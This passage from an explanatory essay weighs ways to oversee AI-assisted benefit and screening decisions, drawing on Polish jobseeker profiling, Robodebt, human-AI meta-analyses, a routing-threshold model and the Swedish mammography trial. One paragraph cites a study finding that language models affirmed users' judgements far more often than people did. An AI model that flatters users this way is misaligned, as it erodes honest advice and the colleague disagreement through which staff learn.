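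To avoid the trap, Crootof and colleagues want regulators to say what the reviewer is for, and they distinguish nine roles. A reviewer may be there to correct errors, give reasons, treat the applicant with respect, take responsibility or slow the process down. Another role is the "stand-in", who is there mainly to show that somebody has done something about the risks of automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers today are stand-ins. The choice of role would change the job at the benefits office, because correcting errors takes time with the papers and giving reasons takes time with the applicant.

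### Poland's jobseeker profiles

When Poland introduced its profiling of jobseekers, supporters presented it as a way to standardise assessments across the country and make spending "rational" and "efficient", according to *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?*, a study of the values built into the tool. Clerks interviewed each jobseeker at a computer and chose answers from fixed lists. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, reports that a question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 permitted answers. Each item of data earned between 0 and 8 points, and the final score determined the jobseeker's profile, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights.

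HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in the first of the three profiles, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. The third profile excluded people from most programmes. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska add in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that the unemployed had no right of appeal. Scott, Wang and colleagues (2022) note that consent to profiling was required in theory, but anyone who withheld it lost their unemployed status.

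The clerk was therefore the only person who could correct a wrong profile. According to early statistics in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, clerks overrode the result in just under 1 in 100 cases. The labour ministry wanted staff to have the final say, but it also wanted decisions to be more uniform. Every override made decisions less uniform, so local managers had a reason to discourage overrides.

A low override rate does harm when the profiles are wrong, and *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the algorithm behind them failed basic methodological standards. Its data on the unemployed were unreliable. Its designers had misapplied a psychometric model, misconceived the main variable, and adjusted the formula to fit their prior assumptions rather than the results of their analyses. Even with unlimited time, a clerk could only have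 moved individual jobseekers to better profiles, not repaired the formula.

Green's first stage could expose this kind of fault before launch. The second stage, public approval, addresses another part of the Polish case. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces decisions that officials made out of public view while turning the law into an algorithm. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that the rules on what data to collect belonged in an act of parliament, not a ministerial regulation, and the government abandoned profiling the following year.

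The Polish evidence also suggests that how people think is only part of the reason oversight is weak. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the job centres, groups the influences on staff under policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. Training clerks about automation bias would have done little about a supervisor who disliked overrides.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used arithmetic instead of AI, which makes its central fault easy to follow. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, then compared the average with what the person had declared for each fortnight on benefits.

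Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the next 13, truthfully declaring no income. The tax records would show A$26,000 for the year, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would therefore count A$1,000 of apparently undeclared income in every fortnight on benefits and treat the person as overpaid. To disprove the debt, the person would have to find payslips, sometimes years old.

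Easing management's pressure for volume would not have helped much if staff checked only the arithmetic in a notice, because the arithmetic was correct. The mistake was treating an annual average as evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that this might not be lawful. In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated this way was invalid, and in 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

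Robodebt supports organisational accountability even if, as supporters of case-by-case review can argue, careful review would have caught many of the false debts. Before the scheme, staff who found a mismatch often asked employers for the actual pay records, and one such inquiry would have cleared the person in the example. The government saved money by removing that work. A junior employee could not change the lack of inquiries or the pressure for volume.

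### Above and around the reviewer

Financial regulators moved towards holding organisations accountable in 2026, partly because AI use was growing. In February, *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* (Jakubowski, 2026) reported that industry participants thought existing validation and control methods were under strain as generative systems and AI agents moved into firms' core processes. In May, *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, thought retaining overall accountability was more important.

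The FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June, gives boards and senior managers a pivotal role in setting and overseeing a firm's approach to AI. It also says firms should define responsibilities throughout the organisation. Human oversight is still one of the report's 12 practices, and the form it takes depends on how risky, autonomous and explainable the AI is.

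This is a milder position than Green's. The FSB offers the practices as non-binding options, and a bank can judge for itself how much oversight a system needs. Green would not leave that judgement to the organisation that saves money by automating. A bank has no electorate to approve its software, so for private firms the nearest equivalent to his second stage would be approval by a supervisory authority.

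*Humans-around-the-loop* (Banks, 2026) looks at the people around the reviewer. Drawing on sociology, Banks argues that professional expertise develops through dealings with colleagues, the system's developers and the people decisions affect, rather than being something a person simply has and can apply anywhere. A precise risk score or a fluent draft can seem so certain that a professional no longer asks a colleague for a second view. Over time the office loses the disagreements through which its staff learned the work.

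Banks supports this with a study in which leading language models affirmed their users' judgements 49% more often than people did. The study concerns AI systems that respond to a user's own views, so it provides little evidence about a tool that only recommends "grant" or "refuse". The wider argument is a theory that still needs testing in offices. But it describes a harm that a manager could easily miss, because a caseworker who stops consulting colleagues may look more productive.

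### Clauses for the benefits office

In the first draft, most duties fell to caseworkers and a team leader. Organisational accountability would move several of them upwards:

1. Owner. The director of benefits answers for the whole arrangement, including the AI system, the time and training that caseworkers get, and the accuracy of decisions. A caseworker's signature does not transfer this responsibility.
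2. Evidence before launch. The director publishes the reasons for using the system, its legal basis and the results of a trial with the office's own caseworkers. The elected council that funds the office votes on whether to proceed.
3. Suspension. The director must suspend the system if errors pass the published limit or if anyone shows that its method is unsound or unlawful. The office keeps a staffing plan for working without it.
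4. Protection for overrides. Managers may not penalise a caseworker for an override with a recorded reason, even if it later proves wrong.
5. Inquiries after an error. Investigators examine the information on the screen, the time available and managers' instructions before they consider the caseworker's conduct.
6. Time to consult. Caseworkers meet weekly to discuss difficult files, and the vendor sends a developer once a month.

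Clause 1 puts one person in charge of both the software and the people who use it. Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act because it split duties between the supplier and the user and left nobody responsible for the combination of software and people. The final Act gives the user more duties but keeps the split. A named director could also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures they could not prevent, if someone else controls the budget and the vendor's contract. The clause is fair only if the director can hire staff, change the workload and refuse the system.

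The staffing plan in clause 3 determines whether suspending the AI system is a realistic option. Suppose a file takes 40 minutes without the system, twice as long as with it. Deciding a thousand files a week would then take about 19 caseworkers working 35 hours each. An office that had cut its staff to ten could decide only 525, and its backlog would grow by 475 files a week. Few directors would suspend the system in that situation, even with clear evidence against it.

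Clause 4 covers only what the employer controls. Crootof and colleagues describe American doctors who must consult a risk score before prescribing controlled drugs such as opioids. The score's maker insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement. But a doctor who prescribes to a patient with a high score risks prosecution, and a hospital can't promise protection from that.

### Who looks at the applicant's case?

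The main objection to this approach is that an executive answers for the overall error rate, not for the decision in any one applicant's case. If the benefits office set its limit at 5%, it could give 50 people the wrong decision every week and still meet its own standard. The director would be accountable to the council for the total, but perhaps none of the 50 would ever speak to anyone who had read their papers.

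Part of the objection concerns dignity, and Crootof and colleagues describe two versions of this argument. In the strong version, a human decision-maker shows respect simply by being human, while a decision by software reduces the applicant to a set of data. In the weaker version, the decision-maker matters because of what they do, such as listening to the applicant's account or giving them a way to contest the result. The case of the Polish clerks casts doubt on the strong version. The clerks met jobseekers in person but rarely changed the computer's answer, and it is hard to see what respect their presence added.

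The weaker version is compatible with organisational accountability, but the procedure has to provide for it. Green's proposal allows an agency to give every applicant a person to talk to. The six clauses above don't require one, so the office needs a seventh, requiring each decision letter to name a caseworker who will hear the applicant and can change the outcome. Applicants who find officials intimidating may never call, so for refusals the caseworker should contact the applicant before the decision takes effect.

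Robodebt shows why a hearing is not enough on its own. From 2017, tribunal members set aside debts based on averaged income. This helped the people who had appealed, but the department did not challenge the rulings or change its method, and it kept sending notices to others. At the benefits office, every successful challenge should also go to the director, who must find out whether the same fault has affected other applicants and reopen their cases without waiting for them to complain.

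## The case for dividing decisions between people and AI

Under both case-by-case review and organisational accountability, a caseworker and an AI system work on the same file. Supporters of a routing rule would instead give each file to whichever of the two handles that kind of file better. They start from the finding that when one party is clearly better at a task, adding the other can make the decisions worse.

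### Joint decisions against the better party alone

The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. On average, the combinations beat people working alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

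AI help therefore improved people's work. But an organisation that cared only about what the experiments measured would on average have done better to let either the people or the AI, whichever was stronger, work alone.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI was better. One research team's experiments show both patterns, using the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to always follow the AI. In identifying birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to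 trust the AI.

Results also differed by type of task. When participants chose from a fixed set of options, as a loan officer or benefits caseworker does, the human-AI combinations did worse than the better party by 0.27. They did better by 0.19 when participants created something, such as a text or an image. This second figure is based on only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

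In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in the benefits office's first draft. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result (0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87) is too uncertain to be useful. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence against joint decisions than for divided ones. On its own, it would support giving the whole job to either the person or the AI, whichever performs better.

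The same team's follow-up, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covers generative AI. Almost none of its studies appeared in the first analysis. AI agents found the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked 30 papers at each stage. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. This time, experiments that divided the work between people and AI had better results. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that finding as exploratory because those experiments may also have differed from the others in other ways.

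### Radiologists and fact-checkers

To divide decisions between people and AI, an organisation needs to know which cases each handles better. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Along with the X-rays, the team showed them an AI's probabilities of disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Many of the conditions have no definitive test, so the team judged accuracy by agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

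The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing them its probabilities did not improve their accuracy on average. The probabilities improved accuracy when they were close to zero, meaning disease was very unlikely, but reduced it when they were in the uncertain middle range. Showing the radiologists the clinical history, which the AI never used, did improve their average accuracy.

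Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray. A radiologist who has already taken a faint shadow into account may count it again when the AI's assessment reflects it.

The team then calculated the cheapest arrangement for each AI score, counting the cost of wrong decisions and about $10 for a radiologist's time. For airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis costs far more, radiologists should take part in about half the cases, usually without seeing the AI's answer. Radiologists who combined the evidence correctly should see it every time they took part. The argument for hiding the AI's answer from radiologists therefore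 depends on mistakes that training might correct.

A later paper, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), tested a routing rule. First, 1,501 online participants judged whether statements were true after seeing the probability given by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When that probability was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have done better to follow the AI. In between, they did better than the AI. When the probability was 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time. About 2,000 new participants then worked under several arrangements.

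| Arrangement | Statements judged correctly |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People see the AI's probability for every statement | 72.3% |
| AI alone | 73.3% |
| AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides where it is confident; people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

Both routing arrangements did better than the AI alone and better than people who had the AI's help on every statement, though the gain over the AI alone was only 1.6 percentage points or less. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them made no significant difference, so nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements between people and the AI.

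The human share shrinks as models improve. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimated the effect of replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model that could search the web. The newer model alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. The best routing rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people, but would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. Having people decide every statement with the AI's help would lower accuracy to 83.0%. These are predictions from the behaviour of the earlier participants, who were not experts. A caseworker who can phone an applicant has more to add, much as the clinical history helped the radiologists.

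### Deriving the threshold

A routing rule needs a cut-off, which an office can find by comparing the expected cost of each choice. Let *p* be the probability that the AI is wrong on a file and *h* the probability that a caseworker would be wrong on it. Let *L* be the cost of a wrong decision and *c* the cost of the caseworker's time. Leaving the file to the AI costs *p* × *L* on average, and sending it to the caseworker costs *h* × *L* + *c*. The file should therefore go to the caseworker when

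*p* × *L* > *h* × *L* + *c*

Dividing both sides by *L* gives the threshold:

*p* > *h* + *c* / *L*

Suppose that at the imaginary benefits office a wrong decision costs €400, a caseworker's time costs €12 per file (40 minutes at €18 an hour), and caseworkers get 4% of files wrong. The threshold for the AI's chance of error is then 4% + 12/400, or 7%. If the AI has a 2% chance of error on a file, the expected cost is €8 with the AI and €28 with a caseworker, so the AI decides. At a 20% chance of error, the AI's expected cost is €80, so the file goes to a caseworker.

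Higher stakes lower the threshold, but never below the caseworker's own error rate. If a wrong decision costs €4,000, the threshold is 4.3%. Under the formula, even a very serious decision goes to a person only if that person is less likely than the AI to get it wrong, which is the biggest difference from case-by-case review.

The gain could be large if the AI's errors are concentrated in files that it marks as doubtful. Suppose that 800 of the office's 1,000 weekly files have error probabilities below the threshold, averaging 1%, and the other 200 are above it, averaging 21%. That gives the 50 wrong recommendations a week assumed earlier.

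| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Cost of errors | Cost of caseworkers' time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI decides all 1,000 | 50 | €20,000 | €0 | €20,000 |
| Caseworkers decide all 1,000 | 40 | €16,000 | €12,000 | €28,000 |
| AI decides 800, caseworkers 200 | 16 | €6,400 | €2,400 | €8,800 |

The last row optimistically assumes that caseworkers are as accurate on the doubtful files as on the rest. They might instead get 15% of the doubtful files wrong and about 1% of the others, which still averages 4%. Routing would then leave 38 wrong decisions a week instead of 16. The threshold for the doubtful files would be 18%, so they would still go to caseworkers. But if caseworkers got 19% of them wrong, the threshold would be 22%, and the AI should keep them.

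The office therefore needs to know how often caseworkers err on each kind of file. Theoretical results also support this. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) cites a proof that a rule using only each party's overall accuracy generally cannot beat both parties. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves more broadly that, without further knowledge of the cases, any method that turns two parties' probabilities into one decision will sometimes do worse than the weaker party, unless it in effect always follows the same one. This holds even when one party is highly confident. Trials on the office's own files would supply the missing knowledge.

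### When the stated probabilities are wrong

The formula works only if the AI's probabilities are calibrated, meaning they match how often it is wrong. Among files to which it gives a 5% chance of error, it should be wrong on about five in 100. If the true figure is 12%, the AI keeps files on which its errors cost €48 on average, when a caseworker could decide them for €28. An AI that overstates its chance of error also wastes money, by sending caseworkers files that it would have decided correctly.

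An office can correct the probabilities if it has past files with known outcomes. It sorts the files into bands by the AI's score and replaces each score with the share of errors in its band. Agarwal and colleagues did this for GPT-4o, using 200 bands. A small office would have to use far fewer, because each band must hold enough files to give a reliable error rate.

Routing helps only if the AI's scores are calibrated and also separate the doubtful files from the safe ones. An AI that gave every file a 5% chance of error would be perfectly calibrated at this office, but the rule would leave all 1,000 files to it. Agarwal and colleagues found that when language models were asked to state a probability in words, their answers often appeared to be rounded, which can make doubtful files harder to separate from safe ones.

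### The Swedish mammography trial

Breast screening is well suited to routing. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes how radiologists in many programmes read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, and many programmes are short of them.

Researchers in Sweden tested whether AI could decide which mammograms need a second reader. They randomly assigned women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that 53,043 were assigned to AI-supported screening and 52,872 to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with a low or intermediate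 score, and two read those with a high score, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% went to a single reader.

The first results, on detection and workload, appeared in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (2025). Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 under standard screening, with no significant increase in false alarms. Radiologists made 61,248 readings in the AI group, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 under standard screening.

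Some cancers found by screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them does not prove that screening has improved. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are missed by screening and diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard double reading group.

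That is 12% fewer, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI-supported screening no worse if they could rule out an increase of 20%, which they narrowly did. Screening also caught a larger share of all cancers in the AI group, 80.5% compared with 73.8%. In both groups, it correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

This is strong evidence for a milder rule than the one in the formula. The software determined how much human attention each mammogram received, but it never decided a case alone, since at least one radiologist read every mammogram. Because the software also marked suspicious areas, the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the markings. The good results also show that the chest X-ray findings do not apply to every kind of AI assistance.

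The ScreenTrustCAD study, in which radiologists and AI software read the same women's mammograms, came closer to testing a full division of decisions. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone detected 0.98 times as many cancers as standard reading, close enough to count as no worse. The review advises against averaging ScreenTrustCAD's results with those of the Swedish trial, because the two were designed to answer different questions.

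### Confident errors, drift and the law

A routing rule is most dangerous when the AI is confident and wrong, because no person reviews the file. Good calibration does not prevent this, since it describes the average across all files with similar scores. Suppose that ten of the 800 files left to the AI each week come from seasonal workers whose payslips use an unfamiliar layout, and the AI gets six of them wrong. If it gets two of the other 790 wrong, its average error rate is 1%, as its scores imply, but most of the seasonal workers receive a wrong decision.

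Under case-by-case review, a caseworker would at least open those files. A defender of routing can answer that the score should not be the only test. The office's first draft already sends some files to a caseworker whatever score the AI gives them, such as those with conflicting income records. Adding the files with unfamiliar payslips would cost €120 a week in caseworkers' time and, at the usual 4% error rate, would cut the expected cost of errors on those files from €2,400 to €160. But somebody first has to notice the errors in these files.

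The threshold goes out of date as the cases drift. If the benefit rules change, files that used to be easy for the AI may become hard while their scores stay the same. Agarwal and colleagues point out that a designer can recalibrate as the cases change, but only when the change is slow. After a sudden change, the office has no new outcomes to recalibrate with, so caseworkers would have to take the affected files until it has some. The caseworkers' error rate may also change once they see only difficult files, so the office has to keep measuring that too.

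The law may also forbid the arrangement, since the limits on solely automated decisions apply to any file that the AI decides alone. An office that must involve a person in every decision could still follow the Swedish model by having one caseworker decide each low-risk file and two independently decide each high-risk file. This saves less money than leaving files to the AI, but a person reads every file.

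### Checking the files nobody reads

The main safeguard is the weekly random sample, which was in the first draft and is now drawn from the files left to the AI. Without it, the office would have reliable outcomes only for the doubtful files, and it could not use those to check whether the AI's low scores are still accurate.

A 5% sample would be 40 of the 800 files and cost €480 a week. If the AI's error rate on these files is still 1%, four weeks of sampling should find one or two errors. If the rate has risen to 5%, they should find about eight. One week is not enough to tell, because even at the higher rate a week's sample has about a one in eight chance of containing no errors.

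A purely random sample is poor at finding small groups. It would include one of the seasonal workers' files about every two weeks, and a single error would look like bad luck. The office should therefore also pick files on purpose, choosing those that least resemble the ones on which it tested the AI. Its routing clauses might read:

1. Threshold. The AI decides a file if its calibrated chance of error is 7% or less. A caseworker decides every other file.
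2. Exceptions. Files with conflicting income records, hardship without papers or an unfamiliar type of document go to a caseworker whatever their score.
3. Sampling. Each week caseworkers decide afresh 40 random files from those the AI has decided, and ten more that the team leader picks as unusual. They do not see the AI's answer first.
4. Recalculation. Every three months, and whenever the vendor changes the model, the team leader recalculates the error rates of the AI and the caseworkers and resets the threshold.
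5. Rule changes. When a benefit rule changes, caseworkers decide all the files it affects until the office has enough outcomes to recalibrate the AI.

To apply clause 3, the team leader needs some idea of what an unusual file looks like. The AI's score will not provide this, because the score is misleading on unusual files. The caseworkers who answer applicants' calls may already know about the seasonal workers' payslips.

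## The case for designing the work with the staff who do it

Supporters of joint design would have asked the caseworkers about those payslips before anyone wrote a routing rule. They argue that staff know where written steps fail, and keep using their judgement only if the rest of the job gives them the knowledge, time and backing to do so.

Herrmann (2026), in *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI*, bases this case on work psychology, which holds that a well-designed job covers a whole task, from planning to checking the result. It also uses several skills, provides feedback and contact with other people, and gives staff some choice in how to proceed. Staff who approve a computer's recommendations all day get little of this.

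Herrmann's examples come from predictive maintenance, in which software reads sensor data and warns that a machine may soon fail. In one arrangement, the AI finds the fault, proposes a repair, books the time, assigns the staff and orders the parts, while a supervisor of many machines approves each step. Herrmann expects this job to become monotonous and the supervisor to trust the system out of routine. Plant operators thought such a supervisor would also lack the experience of looking after the machines every day. In the other arrangement, an operator can report a suspected fault without waiting for a warning. The operator also inspects the machine before a repair goes ahead, which gives them evidence to compare with the AI's, and may propose a different solution.

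Staff also follow managers' rules only partly in their daily work. They rely as well on conventions they have developed together, often in informal conversation. A manager who bases a new procedure on the old written one may therefore be designing for work that nobody does.

### Practices that surround the AI

Herrmann studied two German manufacturers. At a car maker's chassis division with about 1,500 staff, early tests of a maintenance system produced many false warnings. Operators had to inspect a machine after each one, so they began pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent. At a pump manufacturer, data analysts worked out which readings had led the AI to flag a pump, and service technicians judged whether those readings meant a fault or something rare but normal. The team then added what it had learned to conventional software as a rule, and anyone could read that rule when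 it next set off an alarm.

From these cases and earlier work with a colleague, Herrmann describes eight practices:

1. Managers set out who may adapt which AI outputs, and allow time for it.
2. Team leaders prepare and encourage staff to reject or adjust outputs.
3. Staff record their adjustments and discuss them with colleagues and supervisors, who show that they value a challenge to the AI.
4. The team informs other people whom an adjustment affects.
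5. Managers watch for changes in law, technology and the market.
6. Supervisors test the AI and check whether adjustments were reasonable.
7. The organisation connects daily use with further development of the AI, and tries out changes before making them permanent.
8. Managers adapt the task itself, for example by having staff form a view before they see the AI's.

The evidence is thin. The car maker's study used company documents and four interviews, and Herrmann acknowledges that the wider patterns drawn from the two cases lack empirical support. The cases show how staff can contribute knowledge that the AI lacks, but neither compares error rates with and without these practices.

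### When an operator overrides an alarm

The fourth practice is easy to overlook because an override can look complete once the person at the screen has made it. In Herrmann's example, a plant operator overrides an alarm, and a service team must be able to understand that decision.

Suppose the system warns on a Thursday that a pump will fail, and the operator closes the warning without a note. The service team sees an alarm but no repair order. The operator may have inspected the pump and found nothing wrong, in which case the team doesn't need to do anything. Or the operator may have found early wear and decided the pump could last until the plant stops for the weekend, in which case the team should get a spare part and keep watching the pressure. If the operator dismissed the warning because the last five were false, somebody still needs to look at the pump.

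A useful note would therefore give the reason for the override, what the operator checked, how long the decision holds and what should reopen it. Similarly, a caseworker at the benefits office who overrides a refusal because an employer paid two months' wages at once should leave enough information for whoever handles next month's payment. Otherwise, a colleague may see the same odd figure and reverse the decision.

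### Departing from the AI for a limited time

An operator may also want to change how the system behaves temporarily. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) defines "intervenability" as people's ability to depart from an automated process for a limited time or a single case, after which normal operation resumes. For example, some truck drivers switch off the brake assistant near motorway entrances, where cars cutting in set it off, and then forget to switch it back on. An intervention button would suspend the assistant for a preset time and signal when it was active again.

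This differs from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down and may require an awkward restart. It also differs from reconfiguration, which changes the system for everyone until somebody changes it back. Without a temporary option, staff may let a bad result stand or find an unofficial way around it.

Herrmann ranks interventions by the mental effort they take, using a psychological theory of how people plan and monitor their actions. The benefits office could apply the six levels like this:

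| Level | Intervention | At the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reject the result until new information arrives | Set a recommendation aside until a missing payslip comes in |
| 2 | Change the result in one case | Change "refuse" to "grant" |
| 3 | Change data or rules for one case | Correct a misread income figure and run the file again |
| 4 | Change data or rules to see what happens | Try different pay periods to see which one alters the recommendation |
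| 5 | Change how the system treats a type of case for a time | Send all files with the new payslip layout to caseworkers for two weeks |
| 6 | Change several connected cases, allowing for side effects | Delay linked claims from one household after checking the effect on each |

Staff can learn how reliable the system is by experimenting with it. In one of Herrmann's examples, an operator thinks a pump's pressure can vary more than the system allows. The operator temporarily raises the warning threshold, then checks old cases to see whether the system would still have caught the real failures.

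Suppose 20 of 50 old warnings were correct, and the higher threshold would have prevented 24 of the 30 false alarms but missed three of the 20 real faults. If an unnecessary inspection costs €200 and a breakdown €5,000, the change would have saved €4,800 but cost €15,000, so the operator should put the threshold back.

A benefits office has to be stricter about who may do this than a workplace that deals with pumps, because its applicants have a claim to equal treatment. Caseworkers could use levels 1 to 4 on their own files, provided they record any change and never send out a level 4 experiment as a decision. Levels 5 and 6 affect other people's files, so they should require the team leader's agreement and an end date.

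No complete interface of this kind exists yet, and Herrmann cites no tests of whether one would improve decisions. Laboratory experiments are difficult because people intervene in exceptional situations, which researchers can't easily plan or reproduce.

### Building the procedure with caseworkers

At the chassis division, operators favoured changing the AI from the bottom up. A team of operators, foremen and specialists would discuss a proposed change, check it against past cases and try it for a while before making it permanent. The benefits office could write its whole procedure in a similar way.

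Designing the work with staff would start by mapping the task as caseworkers do it now. Someone sits with them while they handle files and writes down every step, including unofficial ones such as phoning an employer whose payslips are always confusing. This can also uncover work that managers don't see. DC 37's *Making AI Work for Labor* (2026) includes a New York City union's complaint that its members have worked overtime to fix AI errors.

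The caseworkers then mark the points on the map that need discretion. Checking a form for a signature needs none, but deciding whether to believe an applicant's explanation for a missing document needs a good deal. For that decision, the procedure should list what to consider and leave the conclusion to the caseworker.

Next, the team tries the draft on past cases. The office has 20 files that the AI got wrong in the imagined pre-launch trial. Colleagues who did not write the draft could work through these, mixed with files that the AI got right. Suppose they miss 12 errors, including five on payslips in the unfamiliar layout that they miss because no step tells them to check the pay period. Adding a one-minute check to all 1,000 weekly files would take about 17 hours a week, so the team might require it only for payslips in that layout. It should test the new step on different files, because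 catching the five errors the step was written for would not show that it catches others.

The team also agrees on acceptable reasons for departing from the procedure. These might include a document the system cannot read, a change in the applicant's circumstances since the application, or a step whose result would break the benefit rules. The list needs an open entry for unforeseen reasons, with a short explanation and the name of a colleague to inform.

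One team then pilots the procedure for several weeks, and the office revises it before everyone else starts. In some countries, consultation has to come before the pilot. National Law Review's *The AI Workplace* (2025) describes a ruling by a court in Nanterre, France, that a company had to consult its works council, the elected body that represents employees, before piloting AI tools. The requirement applied to the pilot because employees were already interacting with the tools significantly.

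### What staff have negotiated

The fullest recent account of staff involvement is *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026). It follows the 2025 talks between Kaiser Permanente, a US health insurer and care provider, and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees. Between May and August, 17 union and 17 management representatives spent more than 150 hours on AI.

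Union members and managers disagreed about when staff involvement should begin. Union members wanted to help define the problem before anyone chose a tool. Some managers thought involvement could not realistically begin before the rollout was being planned, because choosing technology involves confidential information and specialist knowledge, and different parts of the company make their own choices. The word "override" was also contentious. Managers pointed out that licensed clinicians already have the legal duty to decide. The unions asked about staff without a licence, whose experience might still give them good reason to reject an AI recommendation.

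The agreement created a national task force of five union and five management members to discuss AI projects during development. It also promised training and better communication for more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline staff and managers, so that they can propose uses for AI. On overrides, the parties settled for a statement that AI should "complement clinical judgment and professional practice", where "professional practice" covers staff without a licence.

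These changes give staff a place to raise problems, but they don't yet alter the steps of any particular decision. Kochan and colleagues note that the statement of values contains no clear, enforceable limits, and that few of the managers who choose technology attended the talks. The wider pay negotiations then led to two strikes, although the AI terms survived and became part of each local contract in March 2026. The researchers were also involved in the events they describe, since Kochan had presented a framework for worker involvement to both sides. Both sides could comment on a draft of the report.

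Pennsylvania is a closer parallel to the benefits office. In March 2025, the state reached an agreement on generative AI with SEIU Local 668, whose members include staff who provide benefits and social services. *How the Pennsylvania government and a major union agreed to AI protections*, from Partnership on AI, describes a binding side letter that covers nearly 10,000 employees and sets up a joint union-management group. In *Bargaining Victory*, Miller and Conti-Cook (2025), who both advised the union, write that the terms put people at every step of a process, not only at the end, and include monitoring for discrimination. In a benefits office, a person at every step could mean that caseworkers check how the system has read the papers before it recommends anything, when a misread payslip is still easy to correct.

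Involving staff does not always lead to better checks. An Australian media agreement approved in December 2025 requires consultation with journalists before AI tools are introduced. Mondaq's *Landmark agreement restricts AI use* reports that a human editorial employee must also oversee and sign off any output made with AI. That protects editorial jobs, but newsroom staff, like staff in a benefits office, can sign off output without properly checking it.

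Staff influence over the design also depends on how much power they have. *Human-centered AI through employee participation* (Haipeter, Wannöffel and colleagues, 2024) reports that Deutsche Telekom's works council has a say in new AI systems, including a veto. But most of the German studies it reviews find that works councils react to digital projects rather than shape them, and those in smaller firms often lack the resources and technical knowledge to do more. An office without a union or works council can still run the design sequence, but its managers can ignore the results.

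### Fixed steps and room to depart from them

Written procedures make people work in the same way, but designing them with staff means leaving room for differences. Lee and colleagues call this conflict "Taylorism vs. Tailorism", a pun on Frederick Taylor's standardised factory work and the tailoring of work to the case. They think AI could ease it by reminding staff why a rule exists, finding contradictions between manuals, suggesting options that the manual leaves out and running practice drills. They would also keep AI out of some work so that people remain able to do it. Flight crews, for example, still use printed manuals in emergencies.

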